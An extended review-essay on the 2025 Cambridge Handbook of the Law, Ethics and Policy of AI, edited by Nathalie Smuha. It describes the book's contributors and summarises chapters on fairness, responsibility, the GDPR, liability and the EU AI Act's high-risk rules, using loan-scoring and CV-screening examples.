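# The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence (2025), edited by Nathalie A. Smuha

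## The handbook's origin, authors, structure and use in teaching

*The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a collection of twenty chapters by 36 authors on how European societies govern artificial intelligence (AI), and how they ought to. Nathalie A. Smuha, a legal scholar and philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium, edited it and wrote the introduction and concluding remarks. Cambridge University Press published the book online on 6 February 2025 under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text if they give credit and mark their changes. The hardback costs £160 at the Cambridge University Press Bookshop, so most students will presumably read the free online version.

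In *An Introduction to the Law, Ethics, and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha sets one question for the whole book. What part do law, ethics and policy play in governing AI's increasing effects on people's lives and in protecting society's core values? These values are human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and she states that the book assumes a society committed to them. The contributors therefore mostly ask how well existing rules protect such a society, and they don't offer a defence of liberal democracy itself. Smuha defines the subject broadly to include older algorithmic systems that have become too familiar for people to call AI, because they can do the same kinds of damage.

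### The European law behind the chapters

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and is applying it in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and puts its main requirements on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, or has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

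The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Anyone who processes information about an identifiable person needs a legal ground and a specific purpose, and may use no more data than that purpose requires. The GDPR applies whenever a developer trains an AI system on data about people or a company uses one to make decisions about them, although its text never mentions AI.

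European fundamental rights law is based on two texts. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and also its member states when they apply EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights is an older treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger. Under the Convention, individuals can bring cases against states before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Both texts protect privacy and forbid discrimination, and both allow governments to limit most rights if the limit is based in law and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Both mainly bind public authorities. Private companies' duties come largely from ordinary legislation, which is why so much of the handbook concerns the GDPR, the AI Act and related laws.

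### From summer school to book

The handbook grew out of the KU Leuven Summer School on the Law, Ethics and Policy of AI, which Smuha first convened from 28 June to 3 July 2021, with some participants in Leuven and others online. In the acknowledgments, Smuha recalls designing the programme she would have liked to follow as a student. She writes that far more people wanted to take part than the school could hold, though she gives no figures, and that people soon asked her whether she could share the material more widely as a result. Most of the book's authors have lectured at the school, many of them for several years, and turned their lectures into chapters. For example, LSTS (2021), a research group at the Free University of Brussels, listed Rosamunde Van Brakel, who wrote the chapter on policing, among the guest lecturers at the first summer school.

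The 2021 programme was already much like the book's table of contents. AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Summer School*, an announcement of the first summer school, listed seven sectors, and all but AI in legal practice became chapters: law enforcement, the military, healthcare, public services, education and finance. Data protection, competition, intellectual property, consumer protection, liability and labour law each got a chapter too. Three other advertised topics have no chapter of their own. Human rights are discussed throughout the book, and Smuha and her co-author Karen Yeung cover standardisation and certification in their chapter on the AI Act. The book largely leaves out the role of European and international institutions.

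The handbook grew out of a course of lectures by different people, which largely explains its introductory level, recurring themes and self-contained chapters. Because each chapter stands on its own, a teacher can assign one without the others.

| Part | Chapter and authors | Question |
|---|---|---|
| I. Ethics and philosophy | 1. Meert, De Laet, De Raedt | How do machine learning and machine reasoning work, and what would make them trustworthy? |
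| | 2. Müller | What can philosophy and AI learn from each other about intelligence and the mind? |
| | 3. Buijsman, Klenk, van den Hoven | How can ethical theory become practical guidance for people who build AI? |
| | 4. Naudts, Vedder | What is a fair AI system, and can designers reduce fairness to a formula? |
| | 5. Lauwaert, Oimann | Do autonomous systems cause harm for which no one is responsible? |
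| | 6. Hasselbalch, Van Wynsberghe | What would make AI sustainable for people and the planet? |
| II. Law and policy | 7. Dewitte | Where do AI systems collide with the principles of the GDPR? |
| | 8. De Bruyne, Ooms | Who is liable when AI causes damage, and how can a victim prove it? |
| | 9. Bostoen | Does EU competition law reach algorithms that help firms collude or shut out rivals? |
| | 10. Terryn, Martos Marquez | Does consumer law protect people's free choice against AI? |
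| | 11. Vanherpe | Can an AI system be an author or inventor, and who owns its output? |
| | 12. Smuha, Yeung | Will the AI Act give people effective protection? |
| III. Sectors | 13. Molenaar, Baten, Bárd, Stevens | How can AI support pupils and teachers without replacing their strengths? |
| | 14. Dutkiewicz, Krack, Kuczerawy, Valcke | What does AI do to media freedom, and how does EU law respond? |
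| | 15. Verhenneman | On what terms may developers use patients' data? |
| | 16. Langenbucher | What happens when AI scores people's creditworthiness? |
| | 17. Ponce Del Castillo, Taes | What rights do workers have when software monitors and manages them? |
| | 18. Van Brakel | Does predictive policing work, and what does it do to citizens? |
| | 19. Smuha | What limits does the law set when public bodies hand tasks to algorithms? |
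| | 20. Yordanova | Can the law of armed conflict cope with AI in war? |

### The contributors

Seventeen of the 36 authors (47%) work at KU Leuven, counting the emeritus professor Anton Vedder. Nine of them belong to the university's Centre for IT and IP Law. Five other authors have looser ties to the university: Laurens Naudts is an affiliated researcher, Ann-Katrien Oimann is writing a doctorate in collaboration with the philosophy institute, Griet Verhenneman worked in Leuven until 2023, and Friso Bostoen and Sylvia Martos Marquez earned degrees there. Twelve of the twenty chapters have at least one author from the university, including five of the six in Part II. The next largest group, nine authors, works in the Netherlands. None of the 36 biographies lists a main post outside Europe.

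So the handbook largely presents one university's view of the field. Several of its contributors were also involved in European AI policy. In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019, and Yeung, Gry Hasselbalch and Aimee Van Wynsberghe were members. The group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which in Smuha's view arguably helped to move the EU from voluntary principles to the binding AI Act. She may well be right, since the Act refers directly to the guidelines, but she is judging work she contributed to, and her biography in the handbook omits her role. This history makes chapter 12 more interesting, because in it Smuha and Yeung doubt that the AI Act, which their group's guidelines inspired, will protect people as promised.

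Yeung holds a chair in both the law school and the school of computer science at the University of Birmingham, and has studied the regulation of new technologies for more than 25 years. The best-known philosophers in the book are probably Vincent C. Müller and Jeroen van den Hoven. Müller, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the ethics of AI and robotics. Van den Hoven directs an institute at Delft University of Technology that works on Design for Values, a method for turning moral values into design requirements while engineers are still building a technology. He also sits on the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. Van Wynsberghe runs a laboratory in Bonn that studies the environmental costs of making and using AI.

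Two of the lawyers hold positions in the kind of public body they write about. Peggy Valcke of KU Leuven joined the executive board of Belgium's telecommunications regulator in 2024, after fifteen years as a member of the Flemish media regulator. Katja Langenbucher, a professor in Frankfurt who wrote the chapter on finance, is on the supervisory board of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. The contributors also include Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute.

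Companies that build AI appear much less often in the contributors' biographies. Only Imre Bárd's biography records work for a developer of the most capable models. Bárd, a co-author of the education chapter, has been a contracted trust and safety analyst at OpenAI since 2022.

### The gaps Smuha admits

In *Concluding Remarks*, Smuha names two subjects that the book leaves out, one of which is most of the world. The chapters deal mainly with EU law, and she notes that most guidelines on AI ethics likewise come from the United States and Europe, which together have less than a fifth of the world's population. She partly defends the focus on the EU because it was the first to adopt a law on AI that applies across sectors, though she adds that China already had rules for particular uses. But she does not accept that what works in Europe will work elsewhere, because countries differ in their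 economies, legal systems and politics, and AI will affect them differently. She advises reading the handbook alongside work from outside the Global North.

The gap was hard to avoid with this list of authors. Readers who want comparison can find some in *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, from the same publisher, which has chapters on the United States, China, Japan and Singapore as well as the EU. Bell (2025), in *Book Review*, praises its authorship as truly international. It covers a narrower technology, so it complements Smuha's handbook without replacing it.

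The other gap Smuha identifies is the role of international organisations. Individual chapters touch on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the United Nations' efforts on autonomous weapons and UNESCO's work on AI in education, but she would like a systematic study of what such bodies achieve, in practice and politically, and of where they fail to produce norms that more of the world can share. This omission is the more surprising of the two, because the subject was on the summer school's first programme and Valcke, whose chapter is about the media, represents Belgium on the committee that the Council of Europe charged with negotiating the convention.

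### Reviews, notices and teaching

The handbook has received at least one scholarly review. Begishev and Filipova (2025), of universities in Kazan and Nizhny Novgorod, reviewed it in a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Their abstract summarizes the three parts in order and describes most of the contributors as experts in AI regulation, without assessing the book's quality. Their references include five chapters, drawn from all three parts, and Smuha's concluding remarks. Anyone searching for reviews is also likely to find one by Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, but it covers a different book with a similar title. Bell mentions Smuha's handbook only in a list of ten related Cambridge titles published since 2021 or forthcoming.

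Much of the other coverage consists of announcements, which are no guide to quality. The Living Library, a digest on innovation in governance, and the Social Science Research Council reprint the publisher's description. The Hikama Editorial Board (2025) included the book among its journal's featured publications in May, with a summary close to that text. Delft Design for Values (2025), van den Hoven's own institute, welcomed the handbook in March and highlighted the chapter he co-wrote. A short notice from Dawson College, in Quebec, is a little more independent. It highlights Smuha's warning against hype and her interest in how societies governed earlier technologies.

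The legal research site beSpacific mistakenly calls the handbook a 600-page resource, and others may repeat the error. The preliminary pages run to xxvi and the concluding remarks end on page 432, which makes 458 pages. The bookseller Lehmanns gives 460.

The book is easy for lecturers to obtain and use. It is listed in the Directory of Open Access Books and in library catalogues such as Texas A&M's, and its licence lets lecturers translate a chapter or put it in a course reader without asking permission. This doesn't prove that anyone assigns it. The strongest evidence that the material works in a classroom is the summer school, where most contributors presented their subjects before or while writing their chapters.

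The school has also grown. The first edition lasted six days and carried 2 European university credits (ECTS). MediaLaws announced a ten-day fourth edition for July 2024. The University of Hamburg advertised the fifth, the first since the book came out, for 30 June to 9 July 2025. It also lasted ten days and carried 3 credits. The intended audience had shifted from postgraduate students and researchers in 2021 to doctoral researchers, senior academics and lecturers, though civil servants, campaigners and practitioners were still welcome. Lecturers who attend may teach the chapters to their own students, which would serve Smuha's aim of reaching people the school had no room for.

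## What the chapters say about ethics and existing law

In her concluding remarks, Smuha says the parts of the book are joined by the idea that AI does not exist in a "legal vacuum". Older laws on data, discrimination and liability already apply to it, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind, and she wants people to invoke them and authorities to enforce them. She thinks the public debate forgets this because it focuses on the AI Act. Her claim is a reason to start with existing law, but she doesn't promise that it will be enough, and she adds that practically every contributor found gaps in the rules or too little enforcement.

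Several contributors discuss examples such as a bank that uses AI to predict which loan applicants will repay, and refuses everyone whose score falls below a cut-off. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, who rarely learns the reason for it.

### From a value to a design requirement

The handbook's first part, *AI, Ethics and Philosophy*, comes before the chapters on law. In it, *Ethics of AI*, by Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven, argues that the classic ethical theories give little practical help to engineers designing an AI system. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would tell them to build whichever system does the most good, but they can't foresee its effects while the design is still easy to change. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rights, would tell them to respect both privacy and equal treatment, but not how much of one to give up for the other.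 Virtue ethics can lead them to examine their motives and whom they consulted, but it won't settle a trade-off either. The chapter favors "mid-level" theories, such as John Rawls's theory of justice, which address narrower questions and show which facts are needed to answer them.

Design for Values is meant to bridge the gap between these theories and practical work such as building a database. The designers choose a value, work out norms for respecting it in their setting, and turn each norm into a requirement that someone can build and check. Buijsman and colleagues use privacy as their example. One norm that follows from it is to reduce the risk of harm to the people in the data. A requirement that serves this norm is k-anonymity, under which every record must share its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others, so that nobody can single out one person. Our bank might store age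 bands and districts instead of birth dates and addresses, and could then test its data against the chosen k.

The designers should also ask applicants and staff what matters to them. The authors argue that this isn't enough, because people can accept a technology that is morally unacceptable. The designers therefore still need ethical theory to justify their choice of values.

Requirements often conflict. To check whether its score treats men and women equally, the bank has to record who is a man and who is a woman, which reduces privacy somewhat. The designers can rank the possible compromises and choose the best, accept one that is good enough on every value, rewrite the requirements to remove the conflict, or look for a technical solution. Synthetic data, records of fictional people with realistic patterns, might be such a solution, though the authors report doubts about how well it protects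 privacy.

Sometimes the best solution lies outside the software. One chapter describes an insurer in New Zealand that automatically pays every claim its AI approves and sends every possible rejection to a human. Nearly 95% of claimants get their money almost immediately, and anyone who is refused gets a reason from an identifiable person. The insurer could afford this because it knew that fraud was rare. A bank loses more when it wrongly approves someone, so it could not simply copy the scheme. Human review of every refusal would still be a sensible start.

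The method is a good discipline, but the chapter gives no evidence that teams who use it build better systems, and it doesn't attribute the insurer's success to the method. Using the method also depends on knowing what a value requires, which is the hard part for fairness.

### What a fair score would be

Naudts and Vedder begin with the common view that a procedure is unfair when it is arbitrary. A decision might be arbitrary because it was unpredictable, unconstrained by rules, or made without rational grounds. A scoring system can avoid all three faults, because it applies the same rules to everyone and looks for statistical grounds to distinguish between people, but it can still leave a disadvantaged group further behind. Langenbucher, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, describes a German lender, Kreditech, whose system found that a particular font on an applicant's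 device helped to predict default. The company later worked out that an online gambling site used the font. The lender therefore had a reason to refuse applicants with the font, but someone who had installed it for another purpose would be unlikely to consider the refusal fair.

Non-arbitrariness is therefore incomplete without a view of what society should look like. On a distributive view, fairness depends on who ends up with which goods, in this case loans. Rawls, for instance, accepts economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off (and only once equal liberties and fair opportunities are in place), so a bank that followed him would choose the model that did most for its poorest applicants. Socio-relational views concern how people and institutions treat one another. Naudts and Vedder imagine a score that infers trustworthiness from an applicant's keystrokes. A relational critic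 could object to it even if loans went equally to every group, because the bank sorts applicants by a stereotype they can't see or challenge.

A hypothetical example shows why the distributive question is difficult. A bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 80 in A and 50 in B would repay. The bank can approve exactly those 130 people, or it can approve 65 from each group.

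| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| **Perfect score:** approved | 80 | 50 |
| Good applicants refused | 0 | 0 |
| Defaulters accepted | 0 | 0 |
| **Equal approval:** approved | 65 | 65 |
| Good applicants refused | 15 | 0 |
| Defaulters accepted | 0 | 15 |

With the perfect score, the bank makes no mistakes but approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Equal approval removes that difference but leads to 30 mistakes among 200 people, even when the bank knows exactly who will repay. While repayment rates differ, the bank can't have both perfect accuracy and equal approval. Equal approval also treats reliable applicants unequally, since all of them in B get a loan but only 65 of the 80 in A do (81%). It doesn't clearly help the 15 extra borrowers in B either because, as Langenbucher points out, a loan that someone can't repay may leave them in financial trouble.

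But the perfect score may not be fair. If group B repays less often because of past discrimination, a perfect prediction carries the effects of that discrimination forward. Naudts and Vedder cite work by Sandra Wachter and others, who distinguish metrics that preserve existing bias from those that help change it, and prefer metrics that help change it.

Naudts and Vedder warn more broadly against reducing fairness to any such formula. Most metrics measure only distribution. Many compare groups by one characteristic at a time, so they can miss people who face several disadvantages at once, such as Black women. A team that works only on its data may also come to think it has dealt with an injustice that lies in society. And if companies choose the metric, they largely decide what fairness means. The table above has the same weakness, since it doesn't show why group B repays less often or whether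 anyone can contest a refusal.

All of this seems right, but the bank still has to approve somebody, and none of it provides a cut-off. Naudts and Vedder say they are not trying to settle what fairness is. A metric at least makes the bank's choice visible, and it is useful as long as the bank treats it as a check and not as the definition of fairness.

### Who is to blame for a wrong refusal

Suppose a bank uses the score to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and nobody at the bank can explain the refusal. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argue that autonomous systems can create a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for the harm because no one controls what the system does. Lauwaert and Oimann disagree. They argue that a person can be morally responsible, meaning that others could justifiably blame or praise her, even if she had no control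 when the harm happened. In their view, she is responsible if she helped to cause the outcome, made her own considered decision, and knew or should have known the risk. They don't count the machine itself as responsible for now, because blame can't affect it.

They support this with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She couldn't steer at the time, but most people would hold her responsible because she knowingly took the risk. The same applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, because he can't predict which mistake it will make but knows what kinds are possible. By this reasoning, the managers who let a model refuse applicants are also responsible for its errors.

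The example does show that people can be responsible for what happens after they lose control. But the driver had control when she decided to drive, and people blame her because that decision was reckless. Blame is less clear when someone takes a reasonable risk. If a bank has tested its model carefully, and the model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, the managers still know that some errors will happen. That doesn't obviously make them blameworthy for a particular one. Lauwaert and Oimann could answer that a responsible person is only a candidate for blame and may deserve none. That makes the gap easier to close, but closing it then matters less, because there may still be no one who deserves blame.

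Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A model that finds its own predictors, such as a font, is a likely source of such consequences. Their conclusion that autonomous AI need not create a gap still holds, since they don't claim that it never does. In a bank, the more common difficulty is probably that data suppliers, developers and managers all contributed to the error. They rightly treat this as a separate problem, because someone is responsible and the task is to find out who, and for how much.

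They also argue that even if there were a gap, it need not be a moral disaster. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer who repairs the system may achieve that without anyone taking the blame. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which people can do in other ways, such as holding a funeral.

This is less convincing, at least for loans. A bank notices the borrowers who default, but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Nobody will correct such errors unless someone has a duty to look for them. A funeral is also a poor model, since a person refused a loan because of her ethnicity presumably wants the bank to admit a wrong. The two purposes also leave out compensation, which the law can provide without blame by making the bank pay regardless of fault.

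### Discrimination law and the credit score

Langenbucher starts with how AI credit scoring could benefit borrowers. Traditional scores rely on a few facts such as payment history, which recent immigrants often lack. AI can use many other data, including a person's phone and shopping habits. She cites a study that found a traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 whom the US lender Upstart funded.

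The same company also illustrates the danger. An American campaign group tested it with three hypothetical applicants who had the same degree, job and income but had attended different universities. The graduates of Howard, a historically Black university, and New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid significantly more for their loans than the graduate of New York University. Langenbucher suggests that the model may have correctly predicted more defaults among borrowers who face discrimination, or that skewed data may have made its predictions inaccurate.

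Discrimination law applies in either case, but it doesn't give applicants much protection. A lender discriminates directly if it refuses someone because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. It may discriminate indirectly if it can't justify using a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. But an applicant who claims indirect discrimination must first identify the criterion, and Langenbucher expects many claims to fail at this step. Large data sets contain the same information many times over, which she calls redundant encoding, so the model may give the same result without the suspicious variable. Even if the applicant identifies the criterion, the lender will argue that it needed the variable to predict default, which is a standard justification.

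### Data protection and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR helps the applicant more. *AI Meets the GDPR* (Dewitte, 2025) gives the example of a bank that buys a trained model to predict loan defaults. The bank is the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, so it bears most of the legal duties.

AI scoring strains several of the GDPR's principles:

- **Purpose limitation.** Developers often train models on data that people gave for some other reason. They must show that the new use is compatible with the old one, or find a new legal ground for it.
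- **Data minimisation.** A model may improve with every extra detail about a person, which gives the bank a reason to collect more than it needs.
- **Transparency.** The bank must give applicants meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which is hard if its own staff don't understand the model.

Dewitte thinks that developers can usually reconcile AI with these rules. They can drop variables that add little, disguise identities, and decide what the system is for before they collect data, although he admits that this isn't always realistic for systems without a defined use. Langenbucher is more sceptical, because most people just tick the consent box. She also writes that a lender need not notify anyone again when it obtains lawfully collected data from a data broker. That looks too broad, because Article 14 of the GDPR, which Dewitte covers, requires organisations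 to inform people whose data they obtained elsewhere, with some exceptions.

Enforcement is possible but slow. Dewitte recounts how regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the UK fined Clearview AI, which had copied people's photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service. The French regulator then fined the company another €5.2 million for not complying with its order.

For a refused applicant, the most important provision is Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the applicant contest the decision and obtain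 human intervention. A further question is how Article 22 applies when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. According to CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank within a law firm, a bank refused a loan to a person SCHUFA had scored, and SCHUFA declined to explain the score, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it had only prepared a decision which the bank then made. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

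The two chapters where readers would look for this judgment don't discuss it. Langenbucher's text describes the case as pending, and a footnote adds only that the court has since decided it. Dewitte's text doesn't mention it. The book came out fourteen months after the ruling, so this is a real omission. It is also a pity, because the court applied an older law to one of AI's most common uses, and few cases support Smuha's claim better.

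A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came on 27 February 2025, three weeks after the book was published. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh them against the person's rights. The judgment largely settles a debate that Dewitte leaves open, about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

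Lenders must also follow the revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and bars lenders from using data from social networks. Langenbucher doubts that the ban will achieve much, because a model may be able to infer the same information from other data, a problem known as redundant encoding.

The GDPR's protections may weaken. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would make fully automated lending easier to justify. The proposal would also confirm that developers can rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards, and would narrow the definition of personal data. These changes needed the agreement of the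 European Parliament and the member states.

### Proving the case in court

An applicant who wants damages usually has to prove that the bank was at fault, that she suffered a loss, and that the fault caused the loss. De Bruyne and Ooms explain in the liability chapter that this is so difficult with AI because the evidence is inside a system she can't inspect and may not understand, several companies may have contributed to that system, and national law still determines most of what she must prove.

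De Bruyne and Ooms discuss two ways to make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence if the claimant first shows that her claim is plausible and the order goes no further than necessary. The law can also presume part of the case unless the defendant disproves it. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, if an applicant had shown that the bank had neglected a legal duty, that this had probably influenced the score, and that the score had led to her loss, the court would have presumed that the bank's fault caused the score. She would still have had to prove the fault itself, and De Bruyne and Ooms expected national courts to disagree about what counts as fault.

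That directive will not help her now, because the Commission has withdrawn the proposal. It announced this intention in its work programme on 11 February 2025, five days after the handbook appeared online, as it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it in October. The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault. It also imposes disclosure duties and lets courts presume that a product was defective, for example when the defendant withholds evidence.

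These rules will help someone injured by a self-driving car, but they will do little for our applicant. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to a claim. The EU dropped the law that was better suited to a wrongly refused loan. The applicant's best route to compensation is probably Article 82 of the GDPR. She must show that the bank broke the GDPR and that this harmed her, and the bank is then liable unless it proves that it was not responsible.

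## The handbook's case against the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Existing law mostly helps people after an AI system has harmed them, and slowly. The AI Act is meant to prevent the harm by requiring providers to check high-risk systems before selling them. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that this will work. They applaud the EU for adopting binding rules, but find it hard to conclude that the Act offers much more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning principles that nobody opposes.

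The handbook's case starts from the vagueness of the Act's requirements. In practice, the provider or a private standards body will decide what they mean for a particular system, and neither is well placed to judge what protecting people's fundamental rights requires. Since no public authority reviews that judgement before the system goes on sale, a bad one may never be discovered.

### How ethics guidelines became a product-safety law

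In 2018 the Commission resisted calls for a law on AI. The GDPR had only just taken effect, and industry warned that more regulation would leave Europe even further behind the United States and China. The Commission instead convened the High-Level Expert Group, in which Smuha and Yeung took part. About half of its 52 members came from industry. In April 2019 the group published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and transparency, but companies were free to ignore them. Two months later it recommended new legal safeguards. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation, though Smuha and Yeung say nobody will ever know whether the group prompted her.

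The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed turning the seven requirements into legal duties, but only for high-risk systems. Providers would check these systems before sale, much as manufacturers already check toys and measuring instruments. Smuha and Yeung trace many of the Act's weaknesses to this model. A toy works much the same way in every home, whereas the effects of an AI system depend heavily on the organisation that uses it and the people it is used on.

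The Commission kept the model in its proposal of April 2021. In December 2022 the member states' governments, acting through the Council, added a way for providers to exempt themselves. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added remedies and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but accepted the self-exemption and left the model alone. The resulting law of 2024 has five tiers:

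| Tier | Example | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Emotion recognition at work or school | Bans the practice |
| High risk | Software that filters job applications | Sets detailed requirements and demands a conformity assessment |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Requires documentation, and more from models with systemic risk |
| Limited risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Requires disclosure that AI is involved |
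| Everything else | Spam filters | Adds no new duties |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts only four levels, because its pyramid leaves out general-purpose models.

### A CV-screening tool under the Act

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. One is employment, where the list includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, such as software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The Commission can add new uses within the eight areas, but only the EU's legislators can add another area. Smuha and Yeung expect harmful systems to appear that the list doesn't cover.

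The provider might claim an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers a listed system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or merely prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Smuha and Yeung object that this undermines the legal certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

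The objection has little force for a CV-ranking tool. It leaves out the limit at the end of Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work. It is hard to see how software could rank applicants by their CVs without doing that.

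The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the same conclusion. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the guidelines' examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, if the employer relies mainly on the result. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that such a tool can still be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas says that a tool doesn't count as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

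Software that only converts CVs into a common format could probably still qualify for the exemption. The provider would have to document its assessment and, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), explain there why the system does no profiling. It would also have to register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this duty but dropped the summary of the provider's reasons from the register. Outsiders therefore learn less from the register than before, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

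The ranking tool must meet the full requirements. Its provider must use suitable and representative data, keep logs and technical documentation, explain the tool's limits to customers, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the tool is accurate and secure. The provider must also identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable".

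That word gives the provider a lot of discretion. If the tool ranks women who took long parental leave slightly below equally good men, the provider must decide how large a difference is tolerable. It earns money from the tool while the applicants bear the harm, and Article 9, which contains the duty, doesn't require it to consult them. The article also limits the relevant risks to those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information. On one reading, a provider may ignore any risk it can't reduce. Smuha and Yeung point out that the Act's purpose suggests instead that a system with an unacceptable risk of this kind can't lawfully go on sale.

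The handbook describes three ways for a provider to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. The provider can assess its own compliance, relying on its own interpretation of the law. It can pay a notified body to review its quality management and documentation. Or it can follow harmonised standards, in which case the law presumes that the system complies.

The provider of a CV tool has less choice than that. Article 43(2) requires every Annex III system outside biometrics to go through internal control, a self-assessment that involves no notified body. Among Annex III systems, notified bodies are currently designated only for biometric ones, as the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendments. Following a standard is a way to pass the self-assessment, not an alternative to it. This correction strengthens the chapter's case, because even a provider that wanted an official outside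 assessment of its CV tool couldn't get one.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on its software, registers it and starts selling. Public supervision comes afterwards, when a national market surveillance authority can demand documents and data and order the tool off the market. Smuha and Yeung write that the authority can't evaluate a system unless it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. That condition applies to the Act's formal procedure, but the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, requires authorities to check products on an adequate scale, including by sampling. How many CV tools they sample will presumably depend on their staff and budgets.

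Rejected applicants can complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in a decision that significantly affected them. To use either right, they have to suspect that something went wrong.

### Meta-regulation and the standards bodies

Smuha and Yeung call this arrangement meta-regulation. The law obliges a company to set up internal controls that serve certain goals, and public authorities supervise those controls, usually only when they suspect a problem. The arrangement is defensible because a provider knows its system better than an inspector does, and a single detailed rulebook would suit neither a CV tool nor software that marks exams. But it leaves public authorities "twice-removed" from most of the decisions that matter.

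Yeung wrote most of this part of the chapter and drew heavily on a speech she gave in September 2022, nearly two years before the Act became law. She and Smuha argue that the flaws in the Commission's original enforcement plan remain unchanged in the Act.

The standards bodies owe their influence to the EU's "New Approach" of 1985, under which legislators set only the essential requirements for a product and European standardisation organisations work out the technical details. For the AI Act, the Commission gave this job to CEN and CENELEC. Their standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows them, anyone who disputes its compliance has to prove the breach. A provider that relies on its own interpretation of the law risks a large fine if it is wrong. Most will therefore follow the standards, which will in practice determine how much protection people get.

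Smuha and Yeung object to giving private bodies this much power for several reasons. Large companies can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years, but few civil society groups can. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The committees consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, who seldom know much about human rights law.

Their most basic doubt is whether anyone can turn a fundamental right into a technical test, and better committees wouldn't remove it. CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", which suit something an inspector can measure, such as the lead in a toy's paint. But whether an employer has interfered with someone's rights, and whether it was justified in doing so, depends on the particular right and the circumstances.

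Smuha and Yeung are right that no number can settle the question, but part of it is measurable. A standard could make the provider compare how often its tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. It couldn't set how large a difference an employer may justify, which varies from job to job, but it could require the provider to record the result and give reasons for any difference, which a court would find useful. The provider would still make the first judgement, so the standard would reduce the problem that worries Smuha and Yeung without removing it.

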